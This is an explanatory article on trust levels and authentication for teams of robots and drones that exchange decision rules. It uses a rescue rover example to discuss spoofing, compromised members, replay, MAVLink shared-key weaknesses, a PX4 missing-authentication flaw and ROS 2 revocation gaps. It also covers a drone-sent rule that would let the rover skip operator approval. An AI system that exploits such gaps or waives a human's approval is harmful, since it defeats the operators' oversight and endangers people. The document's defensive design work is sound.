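# Trust levels and the sharing of decision rules between cooperating autonomous machines

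## Machines that act on rules and exchange them

Robots, drones and software agents that work in a team depend heavily on the messages they exchange. Most messages carry reports (a position, a temperature, a blocked door) or requests for help. Some carry a rule, an instruction of the form "in these conditions, do this", which a machine applies by itself whenever the conditions hold. A machine that receives a rule may adopt it, or add it to its own working rules. Before it adopts a rule or acts on any other message, it needs a basis for deciding how far the sender should influence it. A trust level provides that basis by fixing what messages from a given source may influence. For example, one source may be able to update a machine's map, while another can also change how the machine drives.

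Mixed teams of this kind already exist. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that a University of Maryland team using drones and Spot walking robots won 1.5 million dollars in the Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. However, Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova (2024), in *Scenarios for Trust Management in Swarm Robotics*, found little research on trust among robots in large groups, and *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still describes estimating trust as an open problem.

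### How a rule-driven machine works

A common design for such machines is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief here is just a stored statement about the machine or its surroundings, such as "battery at 18%". Desires are the machine's goals, and intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. Beliefs may be partial or wrong. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) lists three ways they change: the machine perceives something, reasons from beliefs it already holds, or receives a message from another machine.

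BDI programmers call a rule a plan. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan's usual parts as a trigger, a context and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, the context is a condition that must hold before the plan may start, and the body is a list of actions and subgoals. A floor-cleaning robot's plan might have a low battery as its trigger, a free charging station as its context, and the drive back to the station as its body.

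The robot reads its sensors and compares the readings with its beliefs. Each difference, whether a new belief or one that no longer holds, becomes an event. The robot collects the plans whose trigger matches the event, discards those whose context is false, picks one of the rest and starts to carry out its body. Then it reads its sensors again and repeats the cycle.

The robot checks a plan's context against its own beliefs, never directly against the world. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) formalizes this rule: a robot takes up a plan when an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's current beliefs satisfy the context. A false belief can therefore lead to a plan just as a true one can. Messages can also enter the loop in the same way as perceptions, since Bordini and colleagues class both as sources of external events.

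Their main complaint about existing BDI systems is that programmers often write reactive plans without attaching a goal, so the reason for the plan stays in the designer's mind. The battery rule exists to keep the charge above some minimum, but nothing in the program records that. Within one robot, this makes the software untidy. It also affects exchange, because a robot that receives the rule from another gets the conditions and the action without the purpose, and so has less information for judging whether the rule suits it.

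### A rover, three drones and a damaged building

Consider a tracked rover that searches a damaged building for survivors together with three drones, A, B and C. A human operator outside follows them by radio and normally approves each corridor before the rover enters it. Gas may be leaking. Drone A sends the rover three messages:

- a fact: "corridor 3 is clear";
- a request: "go to corridor 3";
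- a rule: "if the gas reading is below 10% of the explosive limit and the corridor is wider than 0.8 m, enter without asking the operator".

The explosive limit is the lowest concentration at which a gas will burn in air. For methane it is about 5% by volume, so the rule's threshold is roughly 0.5% methane.

The distinction between facts and requests comes from the philosophy of language. Lecture notes by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) take it from John Searle's 1969 book *Speech Acts* and show that the same content, a door being closed, can be stated, requested or asked about. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) turned such acts into standard message types for software. The receiver of an "inform" message may conclude that the sender believes a statement and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver believes it depends on its trust in the sender's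 sincerity and reliability. A "request" message is for an action, which the receiver may refuse.

The fact changes one of the rover's beliefs. The rover's existing rules still determine what it does about corridor 3, and its camera can correct the belief when it gets there. The request leads to at most one trip. The rule changes how the rover makes decisions, and it carries the most risk of the three.

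Part of the risk comes from cases that the sender never saw. Drone A may have distilled the rule from a dozen corridors, all of which it flew through. Because a drone doesn't need a floor, the rule contains no condition about one, and a rover that applies it can drive into a hole. Propane is heavier than air and collects near the ground, so a drone at head height may measure little of it. The rule's 10% figure matches a threshold in a US workplace regulation quoted by OSHRC, the federal review commission for workplace safety, under which flammable gas above 10% of the limit makes an atmosphere hazardous. Air below 10% may still be dangerous, because flammable gas is only one of the hazards listed. OSHA (1996), the US workplace safety agency, told a company that work could go on even above 10% if it followed all the proper procedures. The regulation uses the figure within a system of permits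 and precautions, but the drone's rule leaves these out and treats a reading below 10% as enough to allow entry.

A rule also outlasts the message that delivered it. FIPA's "request-whenever" message comes close to a rule, since the receiver performs an action each time a condition becomes true. But that commitment is between two machines and the sender can cancel it, whereas an adopted rule becomes one of the rover's own. By the time the rover reaches corridor 7, drone A may have crashed, or the operator may have learned that somebody tampered with the drone. The rover will still apply the rule unless it kept a record of the rule's provenance (where it came from and through whom it passed) and something prompts a check.

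*Securing Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 paper by Hayat, Reeve and colleagues for a British defence research programme, treats a machine's freedom to decide as authority that a supervisor delegates to it. The operator delegated some authority to the rover. Drone A has no authority to waive the operator's approval, but if the rover adopts the rule, it will enter each corridor without that approval. Vojnar and colleagues worry about a malicious robot obtaining a leader's role, because leaders can give orders without explanation. A machine whose rules others adopt gains much of the same influence without holding that role.

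Shared facts can also do harm. If the rover already has a rule to enter clear corridors, a false report that corridor 3 is clear can be enough to destroy the rover. A bad rule, however, can repeat the error in every corridor that meets its conditions, not just one.

### Filling in a general rule

How many corridors that is depends on the form in which the rule arrives. A general version has variables in it:

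*If the gas reading in corridor C is below G, and C is wider than W, machine M enters C without asking the operator.*

An instantiated rule is a rule that a machine has put into force with definite values for its variables. With M = the rover, C = corridor 3, G = 10% of the explosive limit and W = 0.8 m, the rule is that the rover enters corridor 3 if the gas there is below 10% of the limit and the corridor is wider than 0.8 m. Drone A's message set G and W but not C, so the rover can instantiate the rule for other corridors without hearing from the drone again. A rover that only stores the general rule has not instantiated it, and the stored copy does not control its movement.

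Who chooses the values also matters. A width of 0.8 m may be easily wide enough for drone A but very tight for a rover that measures 0.75 m across and needs room to turn. If the drone sends the rule without values for G and W, the rover can set them from its own dimensions and the operator's safety limits. This requires a shared formal language in which the variables and their units have the same meaning for both machines.

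### Four bad sources

Suppose the rover receives the report "gas in corridor 3 at 4% of the explosive limit", but the true figure is 40%. Four different things could have gone wrong, and the message alone does not show which.

An outsider may have posed as a member, for instance by using a transmitter in the street to send reports under drone B's name. Faking an identity, a position or a sensor signal is called spoofing. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) also describes the Sybil attack, in which one machine poses as many to gain influence over a group. Cryptographic checks can stop an outsider who lacks the team's keys.

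Drone B may instead be a compromised machine, which is a genuine team member with valid keys but under an attacker's control. Its messages pass any check on who sent them, which is why Gil and colleagues insist that authentication does not equal trustworthiness. Hayat and colleagues rate a compromised machine as potentially more damaging than a compromised radio link, because everything the machine sends becomes suspect and it can also leak information to the enemy. According to *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems*, even a few compromised robots degrade a team's performance by omitting valid observations as well as by injecting false ones.

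A faulty member produces unintended errors. Drone C's gas sensor, for example, may have stuck at 4% after a knock. Gil and colleagues point out that nobody chooses such errors for their effect or designs them to escape detection, so comparison with the other drones has a fair chance of exposing them.

An honest member can also be mistaken when all its equipment works as designed. Drone C may have measured corridor 3 correctly, but ten minutes before a pipe broke. The surroundings may also cause a working instrument to give false readings. An employer's question to OSHA (2005) describes apparently false readings of flammable gas and hydrogen sulfide in a humid area, at a facility with no source of either. Those errors would have kept a rover out unnecessarily, while a failure to detect gas that was present would send it into danger.

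The rover should respond differently to each: ignore the impostor, stop accepting drone B's keys, have someone replace drone C's sensor, or ask drone C to measure again. It is hard to say how often each case arises in practice. Vojnar and colleagues found so little literature on attacks against robot swarms that they worked out many of theirs by taking each task and imagining its opposite. This method identifies possible attacks but provides no record of actual incidents. They also note that other robots cannot validate what a robot reports about itself, such as its battery charge, but can verify what it reports about its surroundings. A rule is harder to verify than an observation about a place. One look down corridor 3 can refute "corridor 3 is clear", but no single look can confirm a rule about all corridors.

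### Trust as reliance for a purpose

For machines, it is more useful to define trust as relying on a source for a stated purpose than as the all-or-nothing trust of ordinary speech. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) make this precise in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*. An agent x trusts an agent y about an action that would bring about one of x's goals, and trust is the mental counterpart of delegating that action. The purpose is part of the definition, so "the rover trusts drone A" is incomplete, since the rover may trust drone A for maps but not for rules.

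Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust as a product:

*degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness*

The three factors are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly x believes that circumstances allow y to do the task, that y is able to do it, and that y will do it. Suppose circumstances are perfect for drones B and C, so both score 1 for opportunity. Drone C has a worn sensor and scores 0.5 for ability and 1 for willingness. Drone B, which an attacker may have taken over, scores 1 for ability and 0.5 for willingness. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.5 for each drone, but a new sensor would raise only drone C's result.

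That is a large part of their case against treating trust as only a probability, and it applies equally to a trust score, which is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how reliable a source or report is. The score can still be useful, provided the rover also keeps the values used to calculate it. The formula also assumes that its factors are independent, which is a weakness because an attacker who waits for the most damaging moment breaks that assumption.

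The rover also has to decide what to do with a score. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold for acceptable damage, because some losses may be intolerable however unlikely they are. With this threshold, the rover can treat the same drone differently for different purposes, because a wrong map may force a detour, but a wrong rule may destroy the rover, or kill a survivor if the rover's motor ignites the gas. Hayat and colleagues take a similar approach to security. They say trust requires both competence and benevolence, but because benevolence is so hard to measure, they recommend testing competence and giving each machine only the privileges it needs.

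### Why machines share rules at all

A cautious designer could let machines exchange only facts, but somebody must then make every decision that the facts call for. An operator who approves each corridor for each machine soon becomes the slowest part of the team. Hayat and colleagues expected manual processing of information to create such bottlenecks. Contact may also fail, since concrete blocks radio signals. A rover that needs approval for every corridor stops at the first one out of range, while a rover with a suitable rule can continue.

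Often, too, one machine has experience that the others lack. If drone A has spent an hour in the east wing, the rover would benefit from starting with what the drone learned there. *Silicon Language* (2026) presents a system for sharing such experience between robots with different bodies. The receiving robot evaluates whether an incoming capability package is useful to it, and the design calls for blending the new capability in gradually and rolling it back automatically if it does harm. In a trial, two robots encoded and translated three capabilities, though an operator helped copy the files. The paper leaves a controlled comparison of robots with and without the packages to future work, so the trial is much stronger evidence that translation is feasible than that sharing is useful.

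*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of robots that learn from one another, reports that robots had to be of the same kind to share policies, which map situations to actions, but that different robots could share experience if they could interpret it. Because the rover needs a floor and Drone A does not, Drone A might do better to send its log of widths, gas readings and outcomes, and let the rover work out its own rule. But a log takes far more radio time than a one-line rule, and radio time may be scarce inside a concrete building.

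## What encryption, authentication and attestation prove

Anyone nearby with a transmitter can send the rover a message that looks like a rule or a log from drone A. Cryptography lets the rover establish who could have read a message, who could have written it and whether it is fresh. Attestation, a separate technique, gives evidence about the software that produced the message.

### One message on its way to the rover

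Suppose drone C reports "gas in corridor 3 at 4% of the explosive limit". Encryption makes the report readable only to holders of the right key, so an eavesdropper can't learn where the team is or what it has found. But encryption alone doesn't show who wrote the report. With some methods, someone who can't read a message can still alter it in transit, and the receiver decrypts a different number without noticing. Modern systems therefore usually combine encryption with a check on the message's origin.

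Of these checks, a message authentication code takes the least computation. It relies on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length that changes unpredictably if one character of the message changes. Drone C feeds the report and a secret key into the function and attaches the result to the report. The rover, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation. If the two results match, somebody with the key wrote the report and nobody altered it afterwards.

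However, the rover could have produced that code itself, so it cannot use the code to convince the operator that drone C sent the report. A digital signature removes this weakness. Drone C signs with a private key it never shares, and the others check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. The difference matters most when messages pass through a third machine. If drone A's rule reaches the rover through drone B, drone A's signature still shows that drone B left the rule unchanged. A code made with a key that all three share would show only that one of them produced it.

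The rover also needs to know that a given public key belongs to drone C. It can check this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an authority the rover already trusts, that ties a public key to a particular machine. *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, by Lassfolk and Kari, describes a message format built on certificates. The drones belong to a military coalition, come from different countries and may never have met. Each drone leaves the depot with its own certificate and the public keys of the authorities that its side trusts. Every message has an extra header with the sender's certificate, a timestamp, a sequence number that rises with each message, and the sender's signature. A drone can identify a neighbour just by listening, before it reveals its own position by transmitting.

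The timestamp and the sequence number protect against replay. An attacker who cannot forge drone C's signature can record a report at nine, when the corridor is clear, and resend it at ten. The signature on the recording is genuine, but it also covers the timestamp, so the attacker cannot change the time and the rover can detect that the message is an hour old.

The receiver in Lassfolk and Kari's design starts with the checks that need little computation. It looks up the certificate's issuer in its list, compares the timestamp with its own clock and verifies the certificate. Only then does it do the most computationally demanding step, computing the hash of the whole message and checking the sender's signature against it. This order lets it discard many invalid messages early. The timestamp check allows some slack because the clocks of different machines never agree exactly. A recording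 replayed within that slack will pass the check, so the receiver has to detect the repeat by its sequence number, but at a first meeting it has no earlier number to compare.

### Message signing in MAVLink

A certificate in every message takes up radio time. MAVLink, a common protocol between small drones and their ground stations, uses a shared key instead. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies a trailer of 13 bytes at the end of each signed message:

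- a link number (1 byte), which identifies the radio or cable in use;
- a timestamp (6 bytes), which counts units of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015;
- a code (6 bytes), which the sender computes as follows.

*code = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)*

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 256-bit result, and the plus signs mean that the sender joins the parts end to end. The secret key is 32 bytes long. MAVLink's term for the code is "signature", but it is an authentication code in the sense used above because both ends hold the same key.

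The receiver discards a signed message if the code is wrong, if the timestamp is older than the last one from the same stream, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the receiver's own time. Each combination of sender and link counts as a separate stream. Otherwise, if a drone used both fast Wi-Fi and a slow telemetry radio, the receiver would discard messages on the slow link that arrived after newer ones on the fast link. The timestamp is a 48-bit count of 10-microsecond steps, which lasts about 89 years and runs out in 2104.

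Cutting the hash from 32 bytes to 6 saves 26 bytes per message and makes a lucky guess more likely. It is still very unlikely. There are 2⁴⁸ possible codes, about 281 trillion, and each random guess has one chance in that number of being right. An attacker who sends 1,000 guesses a second therefore needs on average

*2⁴⁸ ÷ 1,000 ≈ 281 billion seconds ≈ 8,900 years.*

The chance that at least one guess succeeds during a one-hour mission is about 1 in 78 million. This estimate assumes a random key, but MAVLink also lets an operator derive the key from a typed phrase, and a common phrase is much easier to guess.

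The more serious weakness comes from sharing a key. A valid code shows that a message came from someone who holds the key, but not from which holder, because the sender's identity is just a number in the header and any holder can compute a valid code for any header. If the rover, the three drones and the operator's station all use one key, an attacker who controls drone B can send messages as drone C or as the operator, and the rover's check will pass them.

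A separate key for each pair of machines would solve this. The protocol permits several keys, although MAVLink notes that its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link. A team of *n* machines would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 10 for five machines and 1,225 for fifty. With digital signatures, fifty machines need only fifty key pairs. Sabouri (2026) finds in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own keys, while Unitree's walking robots have had flaws in credentials shared by a whole fleet.

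Somebody also has to deliver the keys. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones, accepts a new MAVLink key only over a USB cable, so an attacker cannot replace the key by radio. But PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that the key is stored on the drone's memory card, where anyone who has the card can read it. If a team shares a single key, losing one drone in the rubble can therefore expose every member.

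Its replay protection also has a gap. MAVLink recommends saving the current timestamp at least once a minute, so that a drone restarts with roughly the right time. PX4 saves it only when somebody sets a key or shuts the drone down properly. Most operators just pull out the battery, so the drone usually restarts with the time at which it received its key. Under MAVLink's rules, the drone then corrects its time from GPS, which may not work inside a concrete building.

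### The PX4 warning of March 2026

All of this protects a drone only if somebody has switched signing on, because MAVLink does not require authentication by default. On 31 March 2026, MITRE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), a record in the public catalogue of software flaws, reported that without signing, anyone with access to a drone's MAVLink connection can send PX4 any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. The record, CVE-2026-1579, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the matching notice from the US cybersecurity agency, lists emergency services among the affected sectors.

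The score reflects what an attacker could do, and the record lists no known exploitation at the time. It lists one affected version, a build of PX4 1.16.0 for simulation, but the cause is a default setting rather than an error in one version. PX4's documentation still gives "disabled" as the default. The recommended fix is to turn on signing for every link except USB. The drone also needs a key, because without one it accepts every message whatever the setting is.

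Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three types of message unsigned: the status of the radio link, the positions of nearby aircraft, and collision warnings. These may come from equipment that cannot sign, and a drone that ignored a genuine collision warning might crash. Accepting unsigned warnings means that false ones can also get in. That risk is reasonable for warnings, because a false one at worst causes an unnecessary manoeuvre in open air, but it would not be reasonable for decision rules.

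MAVLink similarly allows some use of messages whose code is wrong. If a drone goes missing with a damaged key, the ground station may still show the drone's reported position, preferably with an icon that marks it as untrusted. The position can help the operator decide where to search, and no command depends on it. A message that fails a check can therefore still be useful if the system limits what it may influence, an idea that trust levels develop further.

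### Identity, permissions and encryption in ROS 2

Larger robots often run ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. ROS 2 is middleware, software that carries messages between programs on one or more robots. The programs, called nodes, exchange messages through named topics. If a node on drone C publishes readings on a topic called "gas", every node subscribed to that topic receives them. ROS 2 delivers the messages using a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service).

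*ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) describes three components that protect this traffic, for authentication, access control and cryptography. Each participant has a private key and a certificate signed by an identity authority, normally the team's owner. When two participants meet, each must prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that they do this by challenge and response, in which one side sends a challenge and the other uses its private key to answer. Every challenge is new, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. The two sides then agree on a shared secret without transmitting it, and use fast shared-key methods to encrypt and authenticate the messages that follow.

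Unlike MAVLink signing, access control also gives each participant a permissions file, signed by a permissions authority, that lists the topics it may publish or read. The owner of the rescue team could allow the drones to publish gas readings but let only the operator publish to a "rules" topic. Drone A then couldn't use that topic to send the rover its rule about entering corridors, even with a genuine signature. The permissions restrict topics, not content, so this works only if the rover refuses to treat text from any other topic as a rule.

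Like MAVLink's, ROS 2's protection is off by default. Even when it is turned on, a badly configured node will start without security unless the owner also chooses the "Enforce" setting, according to ROS 2's documentation. In an example from ROS 2's *Setting up security*, a node that could not find its keys started normally but received nothing, because it could not decrypt the other node's messages. With "Enforce" on, it did not start. A node that receives nothing is safer than one that communicates without security, but a rover that receives no gas warnings could easily treat their absence as a sign that there is no gas.

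According to the same tutorial, secure communication doesn't work between DDS products from different vendors. Robots from two manufacturers on the same team may therefore both have valid security and still be unable to use it with each other.

### Revoked members that kept their access

A team must be able to withdraw access as well as grant it. Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined whether ROS 2 could do so in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They reduced its communication code to 23 key functions, modelled these in a formal language and used a program to search the model for states that violated a security requirement. One requirement was that a robot's actual permissions always match those the owner had set. The search found four flaws, which the researchers confirmed on simulated and physical robots.

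Two of the flaws let a member keep access after the owner had withdrawn it. When the owner issued a new permissions file, the old one still had a valid signature, and ROS 2 had no working way to revoke it. Also, a node loaded its permissions only when it started, so a compromised machine could keep its old ones by not restarting. The other two flaws leaked information about which robots communicated with which. Deng and colleagues designed their search so that every flaw it reported would be real, but it could miss others.

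A software developer, victomteng1997 (2021), had already raised both revocation problems with the ROS 2 project in *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes*. The report named two remedies, issuing new certificates and keys whenever permissions change and forcing the affected nodes to restart. Both are laborious, and the second is hard to impose on someone else's robot. When Deng and colleagues published, the project had added instructions for revoking certificates by hand but had no complete automatic solution. The issue was still open on GitHub in mid-2024.

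Ubuntu's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* reports that owners have been able to add certificate revocation lists since the Humble release of 2022. These lists name certificates that the authority has cancelled before they expire, so a robot with a current list can reject a member whose certificate still looks valid. This deals with the old permissions files if the owner cancels the certificate behind them and the list reaches every robot.

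Shutting out a member that is already connected requires more. Pardo-Castellote (2023) points out in *Provide mechanism for changing the session keys* that a sender may share one session key with several receivers. If drone C uses the same key for its reports to the rover, drone A and drone B, it cannot exclude drone B without giving the other two a new key. The DDS Foundation (2024) announced version 1.2 of the security standard, which includes such key changes for revoked or expired certificates and altered permissions. Changes proposed for version 1.3, listed in OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF*, would add standard settings for revocation lists and for checking a certificate's status online. At least one commercial product goes further. RTI's *Previous Releases* lists the removal of participants from a running system and changes to permissions at run time.

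The default installation of ROS 2 is harder to vouch for. It uses Fast DDS, a DDS product that eProsima's *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth and 11 Years of Fast DDS* confirmed as the default for the May 2026 release too. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-24807* (2025), older versions of Fast DDS accepted permissions from an authority whose own certificate had expired, but the developers have fixed this flaw. In December 2025, another record reported that version 3.3 did not check revocation properly. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-67108 (GCVE-0-2025-67108)* (2025), which reproduces that record with updates to July 2026, classifies the fault partly as a failure to check for revocation again after the first check, and names no corrected version. This resembles what Deng and colleagues had found three years earlier.

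The standard now provides for revocation, and some products implement it, but an owner who relies on the default should test it by revoking a connected robot's credentials before the mission and checking whether its messages stop. Revocation during a mission is harder because a robot out of radio range may not receive the notice.

### Attestation of the sender's software

Every check so far concerns keys. An attacker who takes over drone B can use its keys, so it also helps the rover to have evidence of which software is using them. Attestation provides that evidence, usually signed by protected hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip.

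When the drone starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before handing over control, and the chip stores these hashes in a record that later software can extend but not erase. To check the drone, the rover sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the record, and the rover compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If malware has replaced part of the start-up software, its hash will not match. The random number prevents the drone from answering with an old result.

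This evidence covers only the software that somebody chose to measure, at the moment of measurement. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) found that the usual form of trusted start-up protected a robot only as far as the operating system, leaving out the robot's own programs and the libraries they use. DDS security assumed that the operating system was sound and did not continually check the software it depended on. Designers can extend the measurements to those programs and libraries, but even unchanged official software is not a complete safeguard. In tests reported in *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm sent false reports that passed as authentic under ROS 2's security, although the official ROS 2 programs were intact. The receivers had no independent sensor watching the arm. A rover with its own camera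 on the scene could have compared the reports with what it saw.

Attestation measures a machine's program, but an adopted rule is normally stored as data alongside the machine's beliefs. A rover that has adopted a dangerous rule can therefore still run exactly the approved software and pass the check. The designer could include the stored rules in the measurement, but then every machine that had learned something would produce a different hash, and the receiver would need a list of acceptable rule sets in advance. A hash can show that a rule store differs from an approved one, but not whether the difference is an improvement.

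If every machine in a swarm checks all the others, the number of checks grows quickly. Fifty machines would need 2,450. Collective attestation schemes arrange the machines in a tree instead. Each machine checks the few below it, combines their results with its own and passes the total upwards, until the operator receives a single result such as "997 of 1,000 passed". The time needed grows with the number of levels rather than the number of machines, and a thousand machines fit into ten levels if each checks two others.

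Collective attestation has drawbacks. A bare total doesn't show which machines failed, and adding their names takes more radio time. A machine that has moved out of range looks the same as one that refuses to answer. A compromised machine in the middle of the tree could falsify the results from the machines below it, unless its own protected hardware does the checking and signing. The total also describes the swarm only at the time of the check. The machines keep moving, and an attacker may take one over a minute after it has passed. Collective attestation therefore suits a check before launch better than a decision about one urgent message.

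### Why authentication is not trustworthiness

Computer networks commonly equate proof of identity with trust, so a user who authenticates gets access. Gil and colleagues argue that this fails for machines that act in the physical world, because their behaviour depends on the data they receive and the algorithms that process it, and proof of identity verifies neither. They want a machine's observed behaviour to update the measure of how far others trust it and to influence how those others act.

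For example, drone C's stuck gas sensor can report 4% when the true figure is 40%, even if the report is encrypted, correctly signed, a second old and sent by fully approved software. The rover can be certain that drone C sent the number and still be wrong to enter the corridor. These checks leave even more unproven when the message is a rule. Drone A's signature proves that the corridor rule came from drone A and that nobody changed its 10% threshold to 50% on the way, but it gives no evidence that the rule is safe for a rover.

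Yet the other methods of judging a source depend on authentication. The rover's record of how often drone C has been right is useful only if the reports in it came from drone C. Otherwise an impostor could ruin a reliable drone's reputation or exploit it to gain trust. If the whole team shares one key, any member could impersonate any other, which is a strong reason to prefer individual keys wherever machines will judge one another by their behaviour.

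The table sets each tool against the four possible sources of the false gas report.

| Tool | Outsider posing as a member | Compromised member | Faulty member | Honest but mistaken member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Prevents reading; does not by itself prove who wrote the message | No protection, since the member has the keys | No evidence of the fault | No evidence of the mistake |
| Authentication code with a team-wide key | Exposes a sender without the key | Proves only that some key holder wrote the message | Rules out alteration by outsiders, not a wrong reading | Rules out alteration by outsiders, not a mistake |
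| Digital signature with certificate | Exposes a sender without a certified key | Identifies the machine and stops it from posing as another | Identifies the machine to repair | Identifies the machine to ask again |
| Timestamp and counter, protected by a code or signature | Expose replayed recordings | No protection, since the member can date new messages itself | No evidence of the fault | Show when the message left, but not when the sensor took the reading |
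| Signed permissions | Refuse a sender without them | Limit the topics it can use, until revocation takes effect | Limit the topics it can use | Limit the topics it can use |
| Attestation | Exposes a device without an approved security chip | Exposes changes to the software it measures, and misses others | May reveal damaged software, but not a stuck sensor | No evidence of the mistake |

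## Turning proof of origin into trust levels

Checking a signature identifies the machine that sent a message, but the rover still has to decide what that machine may change. A designer can settle much of this in advance with a scale of trust levels. A trust level limits the harm a bad message can do but doesn't make the message more accurate.

### An example scale for the rover

The following scale is an illustration, not a standard. Each level requires everything that the level below it requires.

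| Level of the sender | Facts | Requests | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: unauthenticated sender | May prompt the rover to look with its own sensors, but change nothing on its map | No effect | No effect |
| 1: authenticated member | May add a hazard to the map; an all-clear counts only after the rover's own sensors confirm it | May start a trip that the rover's existing rules already allow | The rover forwards the rule to the operator and does not use it |
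| 2: attested member | May add or remove hazards | May also change the order of the rover's tasks | The rover may test the rule for adoption if it only adds a restriction |
| 3: member authorised by the operator | Same as level 2 | May order any action that the authorisation covers | The rover may test any rule that the authorisation covers, including one that waives an approval |

If drone A is at level 1, the rover records its message "corridor 3 is clear" but doesn't update its map until its own camera shows the same. It accepts the message "go to corridor 3", drives to the entrance and waits there for the operator's approval. The third message, the rule about entering without approval, goes to the operator, who may notice that the rule has no condition about the floor. If drone A were at level 3, with an authorisation that covers such rules, the rule would go on to the content tests that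 come before adoption, because no level on this scale lets a rule take effect immediately.

The scale is stricter about all-clears than about warnings because a false all-clear can destroy the rover. An attacker could exploit the looser rule for warnings by reporting gas in every corridor to stop the search, so the designer should also limit how many unconfirmed warnings the rover accepts from one source. The scale includes level 0 because a survivor's phone has no team key, and a rover that ignored every unauthenticated signal might drive past someone calling for help.

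Levels 0 to 2 depend on evidence about the sender, while level 3 also depends on a human decision. *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, uses one label for where information came from and a separate record of who granted authority. The operator's authorisation doesn't make a drone's gas sensor more accurate, so the facts column is the same for levels 2 and 3.

The designer also has to choose what counts as a source. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) assigns trust to pairs of a person and a device, because trusting a whole channel would mean trusting every contact who can write to it. If the rover gave level 1 to "the team radio", anyone who gained access to that radio would also have level 1.

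### Permissions and delegation

A certificate can carry permissions as well as an identity. ROS 2's permissions files list topics, but a permission can be much more specific. The operator might sign this one:

- issuer: the operator;
- holder: drone A;
- scope: send the rover into corridors 1 to 6;
- expiry: 15:00;
- further delegation: one step.

The first four entries match the main parts of AIRGuard's authority record, and the fifth lets drone A pass its authority on once. Suppose drone A has to leave and recharge. It signs a second permission that lets drone B send the rover into corridors 3 to 8 until 16:00. When drone B makes a request, the rover checks both signatures, checks that the holder of the first permission signed the second, and keeps only what both permissions allow:

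*corridors: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} ∩ {3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} = {3, 4, 5, 6}*

*expiry: min(15:00, 16:00) = 15:00*

*further steps: 1 − 1 = 0*

Drone A never had authority over corridors 7 and 8, so it could not give that authority to drone B. *AIRGuard* applies the same restriction to the steps of a single task. A step may narrow the task's authority but not widen it.

The limit on further steps matters because each machine added to the chain is another one that an attacker could take over. If each machine had a 2% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, a chain of three would contain a compromised machine about 6% of the time and a chain of ten about 18%. The operator may also never have heard of the machine at the end of a long chain. If the operator revokes drone A's permission, drone B's should lapse with it, but the notice may not reach a rover behind concrete. An early expiry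 time limits the damage even if the notice never arrives, but it can also cause a rover that is out of contact to lose its permissions in the middle of a job.

Permissions can also contradict one another. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a system for software agents in which a policy can permit, forbid or require an action, and can apply to one agent, a group, or everything running in a given place. When two policies conflict, KAoS ranks them by priority number and by which is newer, then removes only the overlapping part from the weaker one. If the operator forbids corridor 5 and drone A permits corridors 1 to 6, the permission shrinks to 1 to 4 and 6. The operator's ban needs the higher priority number here, because with equal numbers a newer message from drone A could override it.

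### Mission orders signed by a human

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on authority for machines that spend long periods out of contact. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) express mission orders in a formal vocabulary that both people and machines can read. Software checks the orders for contradictions, and a simulation then shows whether the vehicle can carry them out.

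In one of the four naval scenarios, an adversary makes a hospital ship transmit a warship's electronic signature. If a robot swarm reacts at once, it attacks a friendly or neutral ship. If its orders require a human to confirm the identification and authorise force, the swarm holds back. The sensors detect the same signals in both cases, but a sensor reading is allowed to trigger an attack by itself only in the first.

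Brutzman and colleagues also propose four qualification levels for unmanned systems. The lowest covers lifesaving work close to the commander, and the highest covers lifesaving or lethal force where an adversary is trying to deceive the machine. These levels limit the tasks a commander may give a machine, while the rover's scale limits what a machine's messages may change. A team could use both, since a drone qualified to search alone may still have no authority to change the rover's rules.

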